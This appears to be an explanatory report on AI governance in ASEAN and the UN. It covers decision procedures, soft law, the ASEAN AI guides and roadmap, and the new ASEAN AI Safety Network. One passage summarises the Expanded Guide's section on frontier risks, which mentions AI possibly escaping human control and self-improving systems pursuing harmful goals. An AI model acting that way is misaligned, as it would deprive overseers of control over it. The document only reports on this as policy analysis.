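# ASEAN and the United Nations in AI governance

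## How ASEAN and the United Nations make decisions on AI

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a regional organisation of eleven states: Brunei Darussalam, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. According to ASEAN, five of them founded it in Bangkok on 8 August 1967, and the newest member, Timor-Leste, joined on 26 October 2025. The United Nations (UN) dates from 1945, has 193 member states and covers almost everything that governments do across borders, from peacekeeping to telecommunications standards. Both organisations now work on artificial intelligence (AI). They produce guides, declarations, resolutions and, more rarely, treaties, but they do not build AI systems and cannot legislate as a parliament does.

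ASEAN and the United Nations matter for AI mostly because of which states belong to them. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) argues that the United States, China and Europe are writing the global rules because they have the computing power, talent and finance, and that this leaves Southeast Asia, a region of over 700 million people, underrepresented. In ASEAN and the UN General Assembly, a state with none of those assets still has a seat and, formally, an equal say.

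"Smaller state" here means a state with little power over how frontier AI is built, whatever its population. Indonesia is a smaller state, though its population of more than 280 million is the fourth largest in the world. No Indonesian company builds a frontier model, and if a developer in California changes what its system will refuse to do, the Indonesian government finds out at about the same time as Indonesian users. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, builds no frontier model either, but it is arguably not a smaller state. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Dutch government influence that Indonesia lacks. Singapore, with about six million people, is a smaller state too, though its officials have done more than any others to write ASEAN's AI texts.

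### How ASEAN decides

Article 20 of the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), the treaty underlying ASEAN's procedures, makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle of decision-making. Consensus means that a decision passes without a vote because no member objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but any member can block it by objecting, whether that member is Brunei, with under half a million people, or Indonesia.

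ASEAN has two ways to proceed when members cannot reach consensus, but both are limited. The ASEAN Summit (the meeting of heads of state or government) may choose another way to decide, but the leaders normally work by consensus too, so a determined objector can also block a decision there. Article 21 allows "flexible participation", including a formula called ASEAN Minus X, under which some members go ahead with a commitment and the rest follow later. The formula covers only the implementation of economic commitments, and members need a consensus to use it. A digital trade rule might qualify, but a rule on testing dangerous models probably would not unless its drafters could present it as economic.

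Article 2 also sets out the principle of non-interference in members' internal affairs. In AI policy, this means that no ASEAN body audits how a member's police use facial recognition or whether its ministries follow a regional guide. A serious breach of the Charter goes to the Summit, where the offending state has a seat, and the Charter lists no penalties. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), which leaders declared in October 2025, as also voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty.

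Critics of consensus say it limits every text to what the most reluctant member will accept. That is a fair description of the risk for AI, where a text could end up with vague verbs, no deadlines and no reporting duty. The argument for consensus is that ASEAN's members include a military government, one-party states, a sultanate and several electoral democracies, and few of them would stay in a body that could outvote them on how they police information. Consensus gives a smaller state a real veto, but also means it can't use a majority to override another member's veto.

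Under Article 31 of the ASEAN Charter, the chair rotates yearly in the alphabetical order of members' English names. The chairing state leads the Summit, the council of foreign ministers, the three Community Councils (political-security, economic and socio-cultural) and the committee of ambassadors in Jakarta. Malaysia held the chair in 2025 and the Philippines in 2026. Myanmar comes between them alphabetically, but ASEAN leaders agreed in 2023, two years after the coup there, to skip it. The Straits Times' *PM Lawrence Wong in Manila for ASEAN Summit* gave 17 November 2026 as the handover date to Singapore, which chairs in 2027.

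The ASEAN chair cannot overrule other members, but it sets officials' priorities for the year. Each chair names "Priority Economic Deliverables", projects it wants finished during its term. Malaysia's included the ASEAN AI Safety Network (MyDIGITAL, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network*, 2025). Before the Philippines took over, a foreign ministry official in Manila promised AI that would be "safely, ethically, responsibly, equitably, and sustainably harnessed" (The Star, *Manila to put ethical AI use on Asean agenda*, 2025). But when the leaders met in Cebu in May 2026, they singled out a planned declaration on AI for small businesses, one of 19 economic deliverables in the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026). Safety work continued, but the main emphasis shifted from safety to growth when the chair changed. Anyone seeking an ASEAN text on AI safety therefore needs a chair that supports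 one, and has to start well before that chair's term begins in January.

**The path of a text.** An AI text that goes all the way to the leaders passes through five stages.

1. The ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI) drafts it. The group dates from March 2024, and Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), chairs it. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, the ministers widened its mandate in January 2025 to lead and coordinate all the important AI initiatives in ASEAN. Governments consult at home in parallel: The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN nations collaborate on AI governance* reported each member taking an early framework to its own stakeholders.
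2. The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM), which brings together the top civil servants of the digital ministries, reviews the draft. Most real objections should surface here, since an official can still change a sentence without embarrassing a minister.
3. The ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), held yearly since 2021, endorses it. Guides and technical documents can stop at this point.
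4. The ministers report to the Economic Community Council, because ASEAN (2007), in the Charter annex as it stood after the update of December 2025, places them under the economic pillar. The foreign ministers, sitting as the ASEAN Coordinating Council, prepare the Summit.
5. The leaders adopt it at one of the two Summits that the chair hosts each year.

The first ASEAN guide on AI ended at the third stage. Singapore led the drafting, with consultations among members, partner governments and companies. The digital ministers endorsed the guide at their meeting in February 2024. In the same statement (ASEAN, 2024), they welcomed a proposal for a working group, which became the WG-AI.

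This order is customary rather than binding. For ASEAN AI SAFE, the leaders adopted the declaration first and the digital ministers endorsed it about three months later, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Texts can also start with other ministers. The science ministers issued their own paper, ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024), though they used it largely to commend the digital ministers' guide and note the new working group. An adviser whose proposal stalls with the digital ministry could try the science ministry, though this might annoy both.

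Outsiders have early access to the working group. IMDA lists the United States, China, the European Union, Microsoft and Google among the group's partners. The group met alongside a Microsoft seminar in June 2025 and alongside a training programme held with Google in September 2025. Smaller states gain expertise this way, but they also hear from the companies they may want to regulate before their ministers have seen a draft.

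The verbs in an official statement show how far a text has got. In the Cebu statement the leaders "adopted" a declaration on maritime cooperation, "agreed to develop" a statement on strategic trade, and "looked forward to" the small-business AI declaration, which they had not yet adopted. "Noted" commits nobody to anything. Insiders' accounts of a text's status can differ. Chua and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that ASEAN had released its Responsible AI Roadmap without endorsing it, while ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, later counted the roadmap among documents approved in 2025. Both may be right, if approval came late in the year. Such differences can be settled by checking the verb in the ministers' own statement.

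The ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta supports this work but cannot compel any of it. Under Article 30 of the ASEAN Charter, members pay for the Secretariat's operations in equal shares, so Laos contributes as much as Singapore. This ties the budget to what the least able or least willing member will pay, so new AI work tends to need a host government or an outside donor.

### How the United Nations decides

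Four parts of the UN matter for AI, and they have very different powers.

The General Assembly seats all 193 members with one vote each. Most decisions need a simple majority, and important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds. Its resolutions bind states only on the UN's internal business, above all the budget, and are otherwise recommendations. Unlike in ASEAN, a state that objects can be outvoted, but sponsors often work for months to avoid a vote because a recommendation that half the members opposed would have little influence.

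The Assembly can also create bodies. It set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026) said the message from the Geneva meeting was that success would depend partly on "concrete actions taken before governments reconvene next year".

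ASEAN's members hold eleven of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. Under Article 41 of the ASEAN Charter, they must "endeavour to develop common positions" in foreign affairs, but they don't have to reach one. They have done so on subjects where they already agree. For example, ASEAN sponsors a resolution every two years on its treaty for a zone free of nuclear weapons, and the Assembly adopted the latest on 1 December 2025.

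The Security Council has fifteen members and can bind every state in the UN. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council has used this power to make something close to general law. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on the most dangerous uses of AI is legally conceivable, but the United States and China, whose companies it would chiefly affect, would have to support it or at least abstain. A smaller state elected to a two-year term can put AI on the agenda during its month as Council president, but it cannot override a veto.

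The specialised agencies are separate organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets. The International Telecommunication Union works on technical standards. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and offers governments a method for assessing their readiness. The General Assembly can make recommendations to these agencies but cannot give them orders, which is one reason the UN's AI work looks scattered from outside.

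The UN Secretariat, led by the Secretary-General, has no vote, but it drafts reports, runs meetings and can appoint advisers. The Secretary-General created the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. The body's proposals had no force until member states took up some of them in negotiations.

### Soft law and binding law

Soft law consists of declarations, guides and resolutions that state expectations without creating legal duties. Under binding law, a state that does not comply breaches a legal duty. A declaration can be soft law even if eleven presidents and prime ministers make it.

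Two ASEAN texts that are not about AI show the difference between a declaration and a treaty. In May 2025 ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration in Kuala Lumpur for the tenth anniversary of the ASEAN Community (ASEAN, 2025). The National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, which keeps a database of ASEAN texts, lists the declaration's entry into force as "Not Applicable". The ASEAN Charter entered into force on 15 December 2008, after all ten members at the time had ratified it, and ASEAN registered it with the UN Secretariat the following year.

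After signing a treaty, each state must ratify it, usually through its own parliament or cabinet. The treaty becomes binding once enough states have done so. ASEAN's law ministers signed an extradition treaty in November 2025, and six months later the leaders were still looking forward to the ratifications it needed. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), the digital trade treaty that ministers signed on 14 November 2026, must also be ratified before it becomes binding.

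Officials can finish a soft-law agreement within one chair's year and revise it when the technology changes, whereas a treaty on AI could be out of date by the time the last parliament ratified it. Governments may also copy a guide into national law, making it binding there. The danger is that leaders take credit for a declaration and fund nothing. A named secretariat, a budget line and a date for reporting back are better evidence that they intend to act than the preamble is.

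### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Official texts use "AI safety" in two senses, so negotiators can agree on the words while meaning different things. The broad sense covers nearly any harm that involves AI, such as fraud, biased decisions, disinformation and breaches of privacy. The narrow sense covers severe harms, such as those from a system that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or one that acts outside human control. The narrow sense leads to demands for tests before release and access to models, while the broad sense more often leads to consumer protection, content rules and training.

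ASEAN mostly uses the broad sense of "AI safety". The leaders' declaration of October 2025 opens with AI's potential and "mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025), and CADE picks out from it the harms of misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity. A few months earlier, Kao had warned of "misinformation, deepfakes, and cybersecurity breaches", as Bernama's *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative* reported. Researchers on the region also use the broad sense. Chua and colleagues define AI safety as "the management of risks associated with AI", although they also recommend regional cooperation on catastrophic risks.

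The narrow sense does appear in ASEAN sources. IMDA describes ASEAN's 2025 guide on generative AI as giving guidance on six listed risks but only exploring "frontier and systemic risks", the more severe category. In Shanghai in July 2026, Kao spoke of a shared consensus that "AI must not surpass or replace humans". Taken literally, that is a limit on AI's capabilities, but nothing else in the speech proposes one, and "replace" may refer to jobs. It would be a mistake to cite this one sentence from a speech as ASEAN policy on loss of control.

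UN texts also tend to be broad. The General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, has "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems in its title, explains the phrase with words such as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", and excludes military AI. In May 2025, a council of former Assembly presidents published a report with a clearly narrower focus. It urges the Assembly to prepare for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems "capable of equaling or surpassing human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks", but it does not commit any member state.

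The broad sense of "AI safety" probably prevails because it is easier to agree on. Online scams are a daily problem across Southeast Asia, and ASEAN already has a declaration against them, while loss of control over AI can seem like a matter for the states that own the laboratories. This puts a smaller state that worries about severe harms at a disadvantage, because a clause on cooperation in "AI safety" will not get it test results or incident reports from frontier developers unless the drafters explicitly include them.

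### Who can do what

The testing column in the table below has the least in it. No ASEAN or UN body can require a developer to hand over a model for examination, apart from the Security Council, which could in principle order states to act. National governments can require it of developers within their jurisdiction.

| Body | Issue guidance | Test AI systems | Bind states | Fund | Convene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
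| ASEAN Summit | Yes, by declaration | No | Only through treaties that members ratify | Can direct work, holds no AI fund | Yes, twice a year |
| ASEAN digital ministers, senior officials and WG-AI | Yes, their main product | Can write assessment methods | No | Small projects, often with partners' money | Yes, including companies |
| ASEAN Secretariat | Supports drafting | No | No | Only its own operations, from equal shares | Yes |
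| UN General Assembly | Yes, by resolution | No | Only on internal matters such as the budget | Approves the UN's regular budget | Yes, all 193 members |
| UN Security Council | Yes | No, but could order states to act | Yes, unless one of five members vetoes | No | Yes, on peace and security |
| UN specialised agencies | Yes, including technical standards | Can write methods and standards | Only through their own treaties | Yes, from their budgets and donors | Yes, in their fields |
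| UN Secretariat | Yes, through reports | No | No | Manages money that states provide | Yes |
| National governments | Yes | Yes, with staff and access to models | Yes, within their own jurisdiction | Yes | Yes |

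## The ASEAN guides on AI and how to apply them

ASEAN's digital ministers have little power to compel anyone, so most of what they produce on AI is guidance. They issued a guide for companies in February 2024 and expanded it to cover generative AI in January 2025. A separate roadmap for governments runs to 2030. All of this is soft law, and a company that follows it must still make many decisions alone.

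### What the 2024 guide covers

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) is mainly for organisations that develop or deploy AI systems, with two shorter chapters for governments. It covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend, such as a program that ranks job applicants. It mostly leaves generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, for later.

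The guide covers "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". This clearly excludes purely military systems, but the phrase could either include or exclude dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, software that counts cattle in drone footage could also count soldiers. The guide's list of definitions does not settle whether such software is covered.

The guide rests on seven principles:

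- **Transparency and explainability:** people know when AI is in use and can get reasons for its decisions.
- **Fairness and equity:** the system does not worsen existing discrimination.
- **Security and safety:** the deployer protects the system from attack and people from harm.
- **Human-centricity:** the system benefits people and does not trick them into choices against their interests.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the company controls who can use personal data and for what.
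- **Accountability and integrity:** the deployer answers for what the system decides.
- **Robustness and reliability:** the system copes with errors and unexpected inputs.

Few governments would object to these principles, and ASEAN drew on earlier lists from the OECD, the European Union and UNESCO. The guide is more useful where it applies the principles to four areas of company practice, which closely follow Singapore's 2020 framework.

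The first area is internal governance, which covers who in the company approves an AI system and who is responsible for it. In one of the guide's examples, Singapore government teams can experiment freely with products built on language models but need approval before outsiders test a product and again before its full release. The second is how much humans are involved in decisions. The third is operations management, from collecting data through testing to monitoring the system in use. The fourth is communication with customers, employees and anyone else the system affects.

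ASEAN recommends that national governments train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote tools that help companies apply the guide, and raise public awareness. It does not recommend that they pass an AI law or create a regulator to enforce one. At the regional level, it recommends setting up a working group, adapting the guide to generative AI, and compiling case studies.

### Choosing how much human involvement a decision needs

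A company using the guide rates the probability that its AI system will harm someone and the severity of that harm. ASEAN suggests weighing the effect on people's livelihoods, the number of people affected, whether the harm can be undone, and whether the person harmed has any recourse. The ratings help the company choose among three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | The guide's example |
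|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The system recommends and a person decides | A doctor using a predicted diagnosis |
| Human-over-the-loop | The system acts while a person watches and can intervene | A driver supervising a self-driving car |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts and nobody can override it | Product recommendations in an online shop |

The guide is unclear about how a system's risk rating determines the level of human involvement. A system with low severity and low probability of harm is "minimal risk" and can run with little human intervention. A system with high severity "and/or" high probability of harm is "high risk", and people should control it closely. These two categories cover every combination of high and low, leaving none for the "medium risk" category that the guide also describes. The guide generally recommends a human in the loop for systems that are high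 on both scales. A system with a low probability of severe harm is therefore high risk, but the guide does not clearly require a person to decide each case.

ASEAN also accepts that human control is sometimes impractical, as in high-speed trading. It warns about "rubber stamping", where a reviewer sees the system get so many cases right that he approves its mistakes out of habit. A company that gives its human reviewer twenty seconds per case follows the guide only nominally.

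### A lending tool in two countries

Suppose a Malaysian bank buys a tool for small personal loans and uses it both at home and at its subsidiary in Cambodia. The tool approves or refuses each loan within seconds, based on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. The guide contains a questionnaire for cases like this, adapted from one that Singapore's data protection regulator published in 2020. The bank could work through it as follows.

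1. **Purpose.** The bank writes down what the tool is for, say faster decisions at lower cost, and checks that the expected benefits outweigh the costs of running it responsibly.
2. **Governance.** It puts the tool under its existing risk committee and names the people who answer for the data, the model and the lending policy. The guide allows this, and smaller companies do not need a special ethics board.
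3. **Harm.** It lists what could go wrong. The tool could refuse people who would have repaid, lend to people who cannot repay, or treat one ethnic group worse than another.
4. **Human involvement.** It might let the tool approve small loans under supervision but send every refusal to a loan officer, who has the time and information to disagree.
5. **Data and testing.** It checks whether the training data represent Cambodian borrowers or only Malaysian ones. It also looks for proxies, meaning data that stand in for a protected characteristic, as a home district can stand in for ethnicity. Then it compares results across groups.
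6. **Monitoring.** It watches for drift, where new applicants come to differ from the people in the training data, and retrains the model when performance drops.
7. **Customers.** It tells applicants that AI is involved, gives reasons for refusals and offers a way to correct wrong data. One of the guide's sample explanations is "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

The bank would probably get a better tool by following these steps than by skipping them, but the guide lacks answers at several points where the bank needs them.

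In the third step, the bank estimates the probability and severity of harm. If the tool handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them, it turns away 2,000 people who would have repaid. The guide does not say whether 2% is a high probability, or whether losing a loan for a motorbike is a severe harm. How harm is defined and computed depends on the context and the sector, so two careful banks could rate the same tool differently and both claim to follow the guide.

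ASEAN's advice on fairness testing has a similar gap. It recommends testing for unfair outcomes and points to software that can do it, but doesn't choose a measure of fairness or say how large a difference between groups is too large. If borrowers in one group tend to have lower incomes and repay less often, a single standard of credit risk will usually produce a lower approval rate for that group, and equal approval rates would require different standards. A single standard and equal approval rates are both recognised ideas of fairness, but the bank usually cannot satisfy both. ASEAN also advises companies to avoid using characteristics such as ethnicity to drive decisions, while encouraging them to use the same characteristics to check for bias. The bank may therefore need to hold sensitive data that its tool should not use, and only national law determines whether it is allowed to hold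 that data.

The second country raises legal questions that the guide leaves to national law. The guide names data protection laws in six member states, including Malaysia but not Cambodia, and tells companies to obey the law wherever they operate. It does not establish that an assessment done in Malaysia is valid in Cambodia, or specify which regulator should hear a complaint when the borrower is Cambodian and the people who run the model are Malaysian. "Interoperability" between countries is one of the guide's stated aims, but the bank will still need separate legal advice in each country.

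ASEAN considers it "reasonable" to let a human review an automated decision that significantly affects someone, but the guide gives a refused borrower no right to demand a review. The bank should keep its completed questionnaire for audits, but has no duty to send it to anyone. A cautious bank could fill some of these gaps by setting its thresholds before it sees the test results, applying the stricter country's rules in both countries, and giving the questionnaire to both central banks.

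### Who shaped the 2024 guide

Singapore led the drafting of the guide and also shaped its content. The four areas of practice and the questionnaire come from Singaporean models, and three of the six organisations in the use cases are Singaporean. The other three are the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, the Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company Gojek, and the global accounting firm EY.

Companies and foreign governments also tried to shape the ASEAN guide. Reuters reported in July 2023 that EU officials were urging Asian governments, including Singapore and the Philippines, to adopt rules like those in the EU's planned AI Act, but were getting a lukewarm response. That October, it reported that a confidential draft of the guide had gone to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The draft was voluntary and, unlike the EU's act, did not define unacceptable uses of AI. The reports do not show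 which passages, if any, the companies changed.

The ministers endorsed the guide on 2 February 2024, and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* praised its "light-touch" approach as more pragmatic than the EU's. In a bulletin for companies later that year, ASEAN (2024) also called the guide "business-friendly". The outcome suited industry and was clearly not what the EU wanted, but most ASEAN governments had their own reasons to avoid strict rules.

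### What the Expanded Guide adds

The digital ministers launched the guide's sequel on generative AI at their meeting in January 2025. Adoption was again voluntary, as Juwita (2025), in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, reported. In the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, ASEAN (2025) works from six risks that the 2024 guide had already listed:

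- mistakes that sound convincing, such as wrong medical advice
- inaccurate answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential information
- biases that the model picks up from its training data

The 2024 guide mostly addresses companies, whereas the Expanded Guide makes recommendations to ASEAN-level policymakers and expressly leaves out recommendations to national ones. The Expanded Guide describes well the problem the bank would face if it added a chatbot to explain its refusals and the chatbot invented a reason. It offers the bank some examples of good practice, but nothing like the questionnaire.

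Its recommendations cover nine areas: accountability, data, development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), research on safety and alignment, and uses of AI for the public good. In each area, ASEAN lists things it could "explore". The more concrete ideas include a shared definition of an AI incident, tests that reflect the region's languages and cultures, an agreed list of evaluation tools, and a standard set of facts that developers would disclose to the companies using their models.

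The Expanded Guide discusses dangerous capabilities and loss of control in a separate section on "frontier and systemic risks", and ASEAN lists both under "future consideration". The section refers to systems that could help someone build biological weapons or carry out effective cyberattacks. It also describes disagreement among experts over whether AI could become independent of human constraint, and the possibility that self-improving systems might pursue goals that harm people.

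The recommendations that follow barely address these dangers. The security chapter mentions frontier risks, but its examples are phishing and AI-written code. The research chapter proposes that researchers and national AI safety institutes share their work. ASEAN does not propose testing models for weapons-related abilities or setting a level of danger at which a developer should stop. ASEAN also reports a "broad consensus" that AI at the time could not escape human control. AI has advanced a great deal since January 2025, so that statement is not a reliable description of present systems.

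The section is still useful to a smaller state worried about severe harms. All the member states developed the text together, so a negotiator can cite biological weapons and loss of control as subjects ASEAN has already accepted in writing, which is easier than raising them as new topics.

The consulting firm Accenture has an unusual number of roles in the document. Its experts advised on the text, and its internal AI programme is one of the four case studies. The headline estimate, that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific through 2038, also comes from an Accenture report. A government using the document to plan its own rules should know about these roles, though they don't make the advice wrong.

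### The Responsible AI Roadmap

The *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025-2030)* (ASEAN, 2025) is a plan for governments. It starts with an analysis of gaps in each country's readiness, which leads to recommendations and then to actions. The results of those actions feed into the next round of analysis.

Some of the actions are for ASEAN as a whole, such as regional training and platforms for sharing data. The rest are for individual states, which a scoring method sorts into three tiers.

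| Tier | Governance | Skills | Managing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Write a national AI strategy and name a body to run it | Build basic digital and AI skills | Enforce data protection, build basic cybersecurity and begin monitoring risks |
| Promising | Give the national body power to coordinate ministries | Improve data skills and spread AI among businesses | Promote risk tools and set up a sandbox, where companies try out AI under supervision |
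| Advanced | Revise existing frameworks and share data between agencies | Train specialists, including in AI ethics | Develop stronger cybersecurity and privacy technology |

An official in an "emerging" state should probably start with the national body responsible for AI, since the roadmap attributes much of the region's slow progress to unclear mandates and poor coordination. Without such a body, often no one takes responsibility for the national strategy.

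The roadmap also identifies eight regional priorities: public-sector skills, start-ups, infrastructure, community participation, data-sharing platforms, dialogue on governance, cross-border projects and a voice in global forums. They do not include testing models, reporting incidents or preparing for severe harms. The roadmap is a plan for adopting AI responsibly, so a state that wants a plan for AI safety in the narrow sense will have to write most of it itself.

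It remains hard to establish whether ASEAN approved the roadmap in 2025, as Kao has said, or only released it, as Chua and colleagues wrote that August. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted* dates the adoption to 5 March 2025, about seven weeks after the digital ministers' annual meeting. If that date is right, any approval came either at the meeting, before the adoption, or by some other route.

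The roadmap's opening pages do not settle the question. They contain no endorsement, and a disclaimer makes DAI, an American development contractor, responsible for the contents. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which the US government closed later in 2025, paid for the work.

It is safest to say that ASEAN published the roadmap, which it lists among its publications, and that its Secretary-General regards it as approved. The difference between publication and endorsement matters less than it may seem, because endorsement would not have made the roadmap binding. The loss of USAID may matter more, because it leaves the five-year plan without its original donor.

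### Whether voluntary guidance changes anything

Critics say that a voluntary guide changes little because the companies that follow it are mostly those that would have behaved well anyway. *Advancing Responsible AI*, from ASEAN's own business advisory council (ASEAN-BAC), raised a related concern, warning that "blueprints alone are not enough" and that the results depend on how people apply them locally.

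The usual argument for guidance over regulation is that member states differ too much for uniform rules. The US-ASEAN Business Council pointed to differences in digital readiness, governance systems and institutional capacity. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, writing in the National Law Review, called guidance in place of regulation a "healthy balance" for a region where many markets are at an early stage. Both organizations have clients who prefer light rules, so their approval is weak evidence by itself. But the roadmap independently reports large gaps in infrastructure, skills and institutions, and says top-down approaches "seldom deliver results in ASEAN".

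The reply is right about uniform rules, but it does not justify having no duties at all. The roadmap's three tiers already let ASEAN give different tasks to states with different capacities. It could, for example, ask every government to report each year how many companies had used the questionnaire, which would cost little even in the poorest member state. For now, governments that want binding duties have to legislate at home, as Vietnam did in December 2025.

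There is little evidence that the guides are being used. ASEAN has followed its own advice, setting up the recommended working group and adapting the guide to generative AI within a year. Cambodia's industry and science ministry has a Khmer version of ASEAN's Expanded Guide on its website, so at least one government thought its officials or companies should read it. The 2024 guide was also a "champion" in an international prize contest, according to ITU's *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, but the prize doesn't show that anyone uses the guide.

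The case studies in the guides are weak evidence too, because some of the practices are older than the guides. Accenture began its programme in 2022, and Singapore's education ministry announced its AI learning system in 2019. Better evidence would be a central bank that refers to the guide in its supervision of lenders, or a company that changed a product after completing the questionnaire.

### The Digital Masterplan 2030 and the Hanoi Digital Declaration

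ASEAN produced the 2024 guide partly because its Digital Masterplan 2025 called for regional guidance on AI governance and ethics (action 2.7). Officials could cite that action to justify their work on the subject. The Digital Masterplan 2030 has now replaced the 2025 plan, so new proposals need to fit the new plan's actions instead. This is awkward for the roadmap, which runs until 2030 but takes its priorities from the 2025 plan.

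The digital ministers issued the Hanoi Digital Declaration in January 2026. Neither the declaration nor the masterplan binds companies, so the guide remains voluntary for the bank in Malaysia and Cambodia, and the questions remain unanswered.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network may take over the work of applying the guides and the roadmap. Antara News' *ASEAN's 2045 vision powered by technology transformation* describes the network as the means of putting the roadmap into practice. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* lists both guides and the roadmap among the texts that will guide the network, and adds that the network is aligned with the Masterplan 2030. Until now, national officials have applied these documents on top of their other jobs, so a network with its own staff could make a real difference.

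## Setting up the ASEAN AI Safety Network

The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) is the first ASEAN body devoted to AI safety. Malaysia is the lead government, and Kuala Lumpur is the host city. It is much less clear whether the network has staff, funding or a start date.

### From a Malaysian project to a declaration

The digital ministers endorsed Malaysia's project at their meeting in Bangkok in January 2025, and Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members. A policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum did this work, according to MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian agency that hosts the centre. The study is weak evidence that other members would pay for the network, because the government that hoped to host it also assessed its feasibility. That is hard to avoid when the ASEAN Secretariat has so little money.

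By August 2025 officials were drafting the declaration under Malaysia's leadership, according to Kao's *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (2025). An initial rollout was then planned by early 2026, The Sun reported in *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025). The leaders adopted the declaration on 26 October, only nine months after the ministers had endorsed the project.

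The leaders moved quickly, partly by leaving the hardest questions open. According to CADE's summary of the text, they told the digital ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and asked Malaysia to bring a formal proposal to the ministers' next meeting. In December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) still forecast only that the network would launch sometime in 2026.

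When the ministers endorsed the leaders' declaration in Hanoi in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). Neither that report nor ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) includes an operating plan or funding model.

In the Hanoi text, the ministers kept the WG-AI in charge of cooperation on AI and named the network as one of its "supporting mechanisms", so a secretariat in Malaysia will support a group led from Singapore. This could work well, because Singapore has the region's most experienced testers. But if the two governments want different things from the network, Malaysia probably can't push ahead alone.

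### What the declaration asks the network to do

According to CADE's summary, the declaration gives the network four main jobs: sharing knowledge, coordinating research, bringing different disciplines together, and supporting national and regional safeguards. MyDIGITAL adds that the network should build members' capacity and encourage them to adopt AI safety practices. These are all forms of help, and neither account lists testing models, receiving incident reports or investigating companies among the network's tasks.

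The network is also voluntary and non-binding. If Thailand's health ministry discovered that a chatbot was giving dangerous advice in Thai, it could tell the network, which could pass the warning to Laos, where many people understand Thai. Neither the ministry nor the network would have a duty to share the warning, and the developer would have no duty to answer either.

The declaration names civil society as a partner, alongside companies, universities and ASEAN's dialogue partners (the outside powers it holds regular talks with). A consumer group in Manila could cite this when asking to join a meeting, though the network could still decline.

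The funding clause calls for a "sustainable" model but does not specify one. The network could draw on four obvious sources of funding, and each would change what it can do.

| Who pays | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| All members equally | Every member has a stake | The poorest or least interested member limits the budget |
| Malaysia, as host | Fast, with no negotiation | Others may see a Malaysian project, and a new government could cut it |
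| Partner governments | Could bring technical staff as well as money | Priorities follow the donor, and donors leave |
| AI companies | They have the most money and expertise | They would be paying for scrutiny of their own products |

ASEAN has already faced the third problem, when its roadmap on responsible AI lost its American donor in the first year. The AHA Centre, ASEAN's disaster coordination centre in Jakarta, is a more encouraging precedent. Members set it up by signed agreement in 2011 and contribute to its costs, and Japan has long supported it. A similar mix would suit the AI network, with Malaysia paying for the office, members making a small regular contribution, and partners funding particular projects. Company money would be acceptable for training courses but not for tests.

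### Whether the network has started work

On 18 July 2026, Kao said in Shanghai that ASEAN AI SAFE "will be formally established within this year". So the network did not formally exist nine months after the leaders' declaration, and the rollout planned for early 2026 had been delayed.

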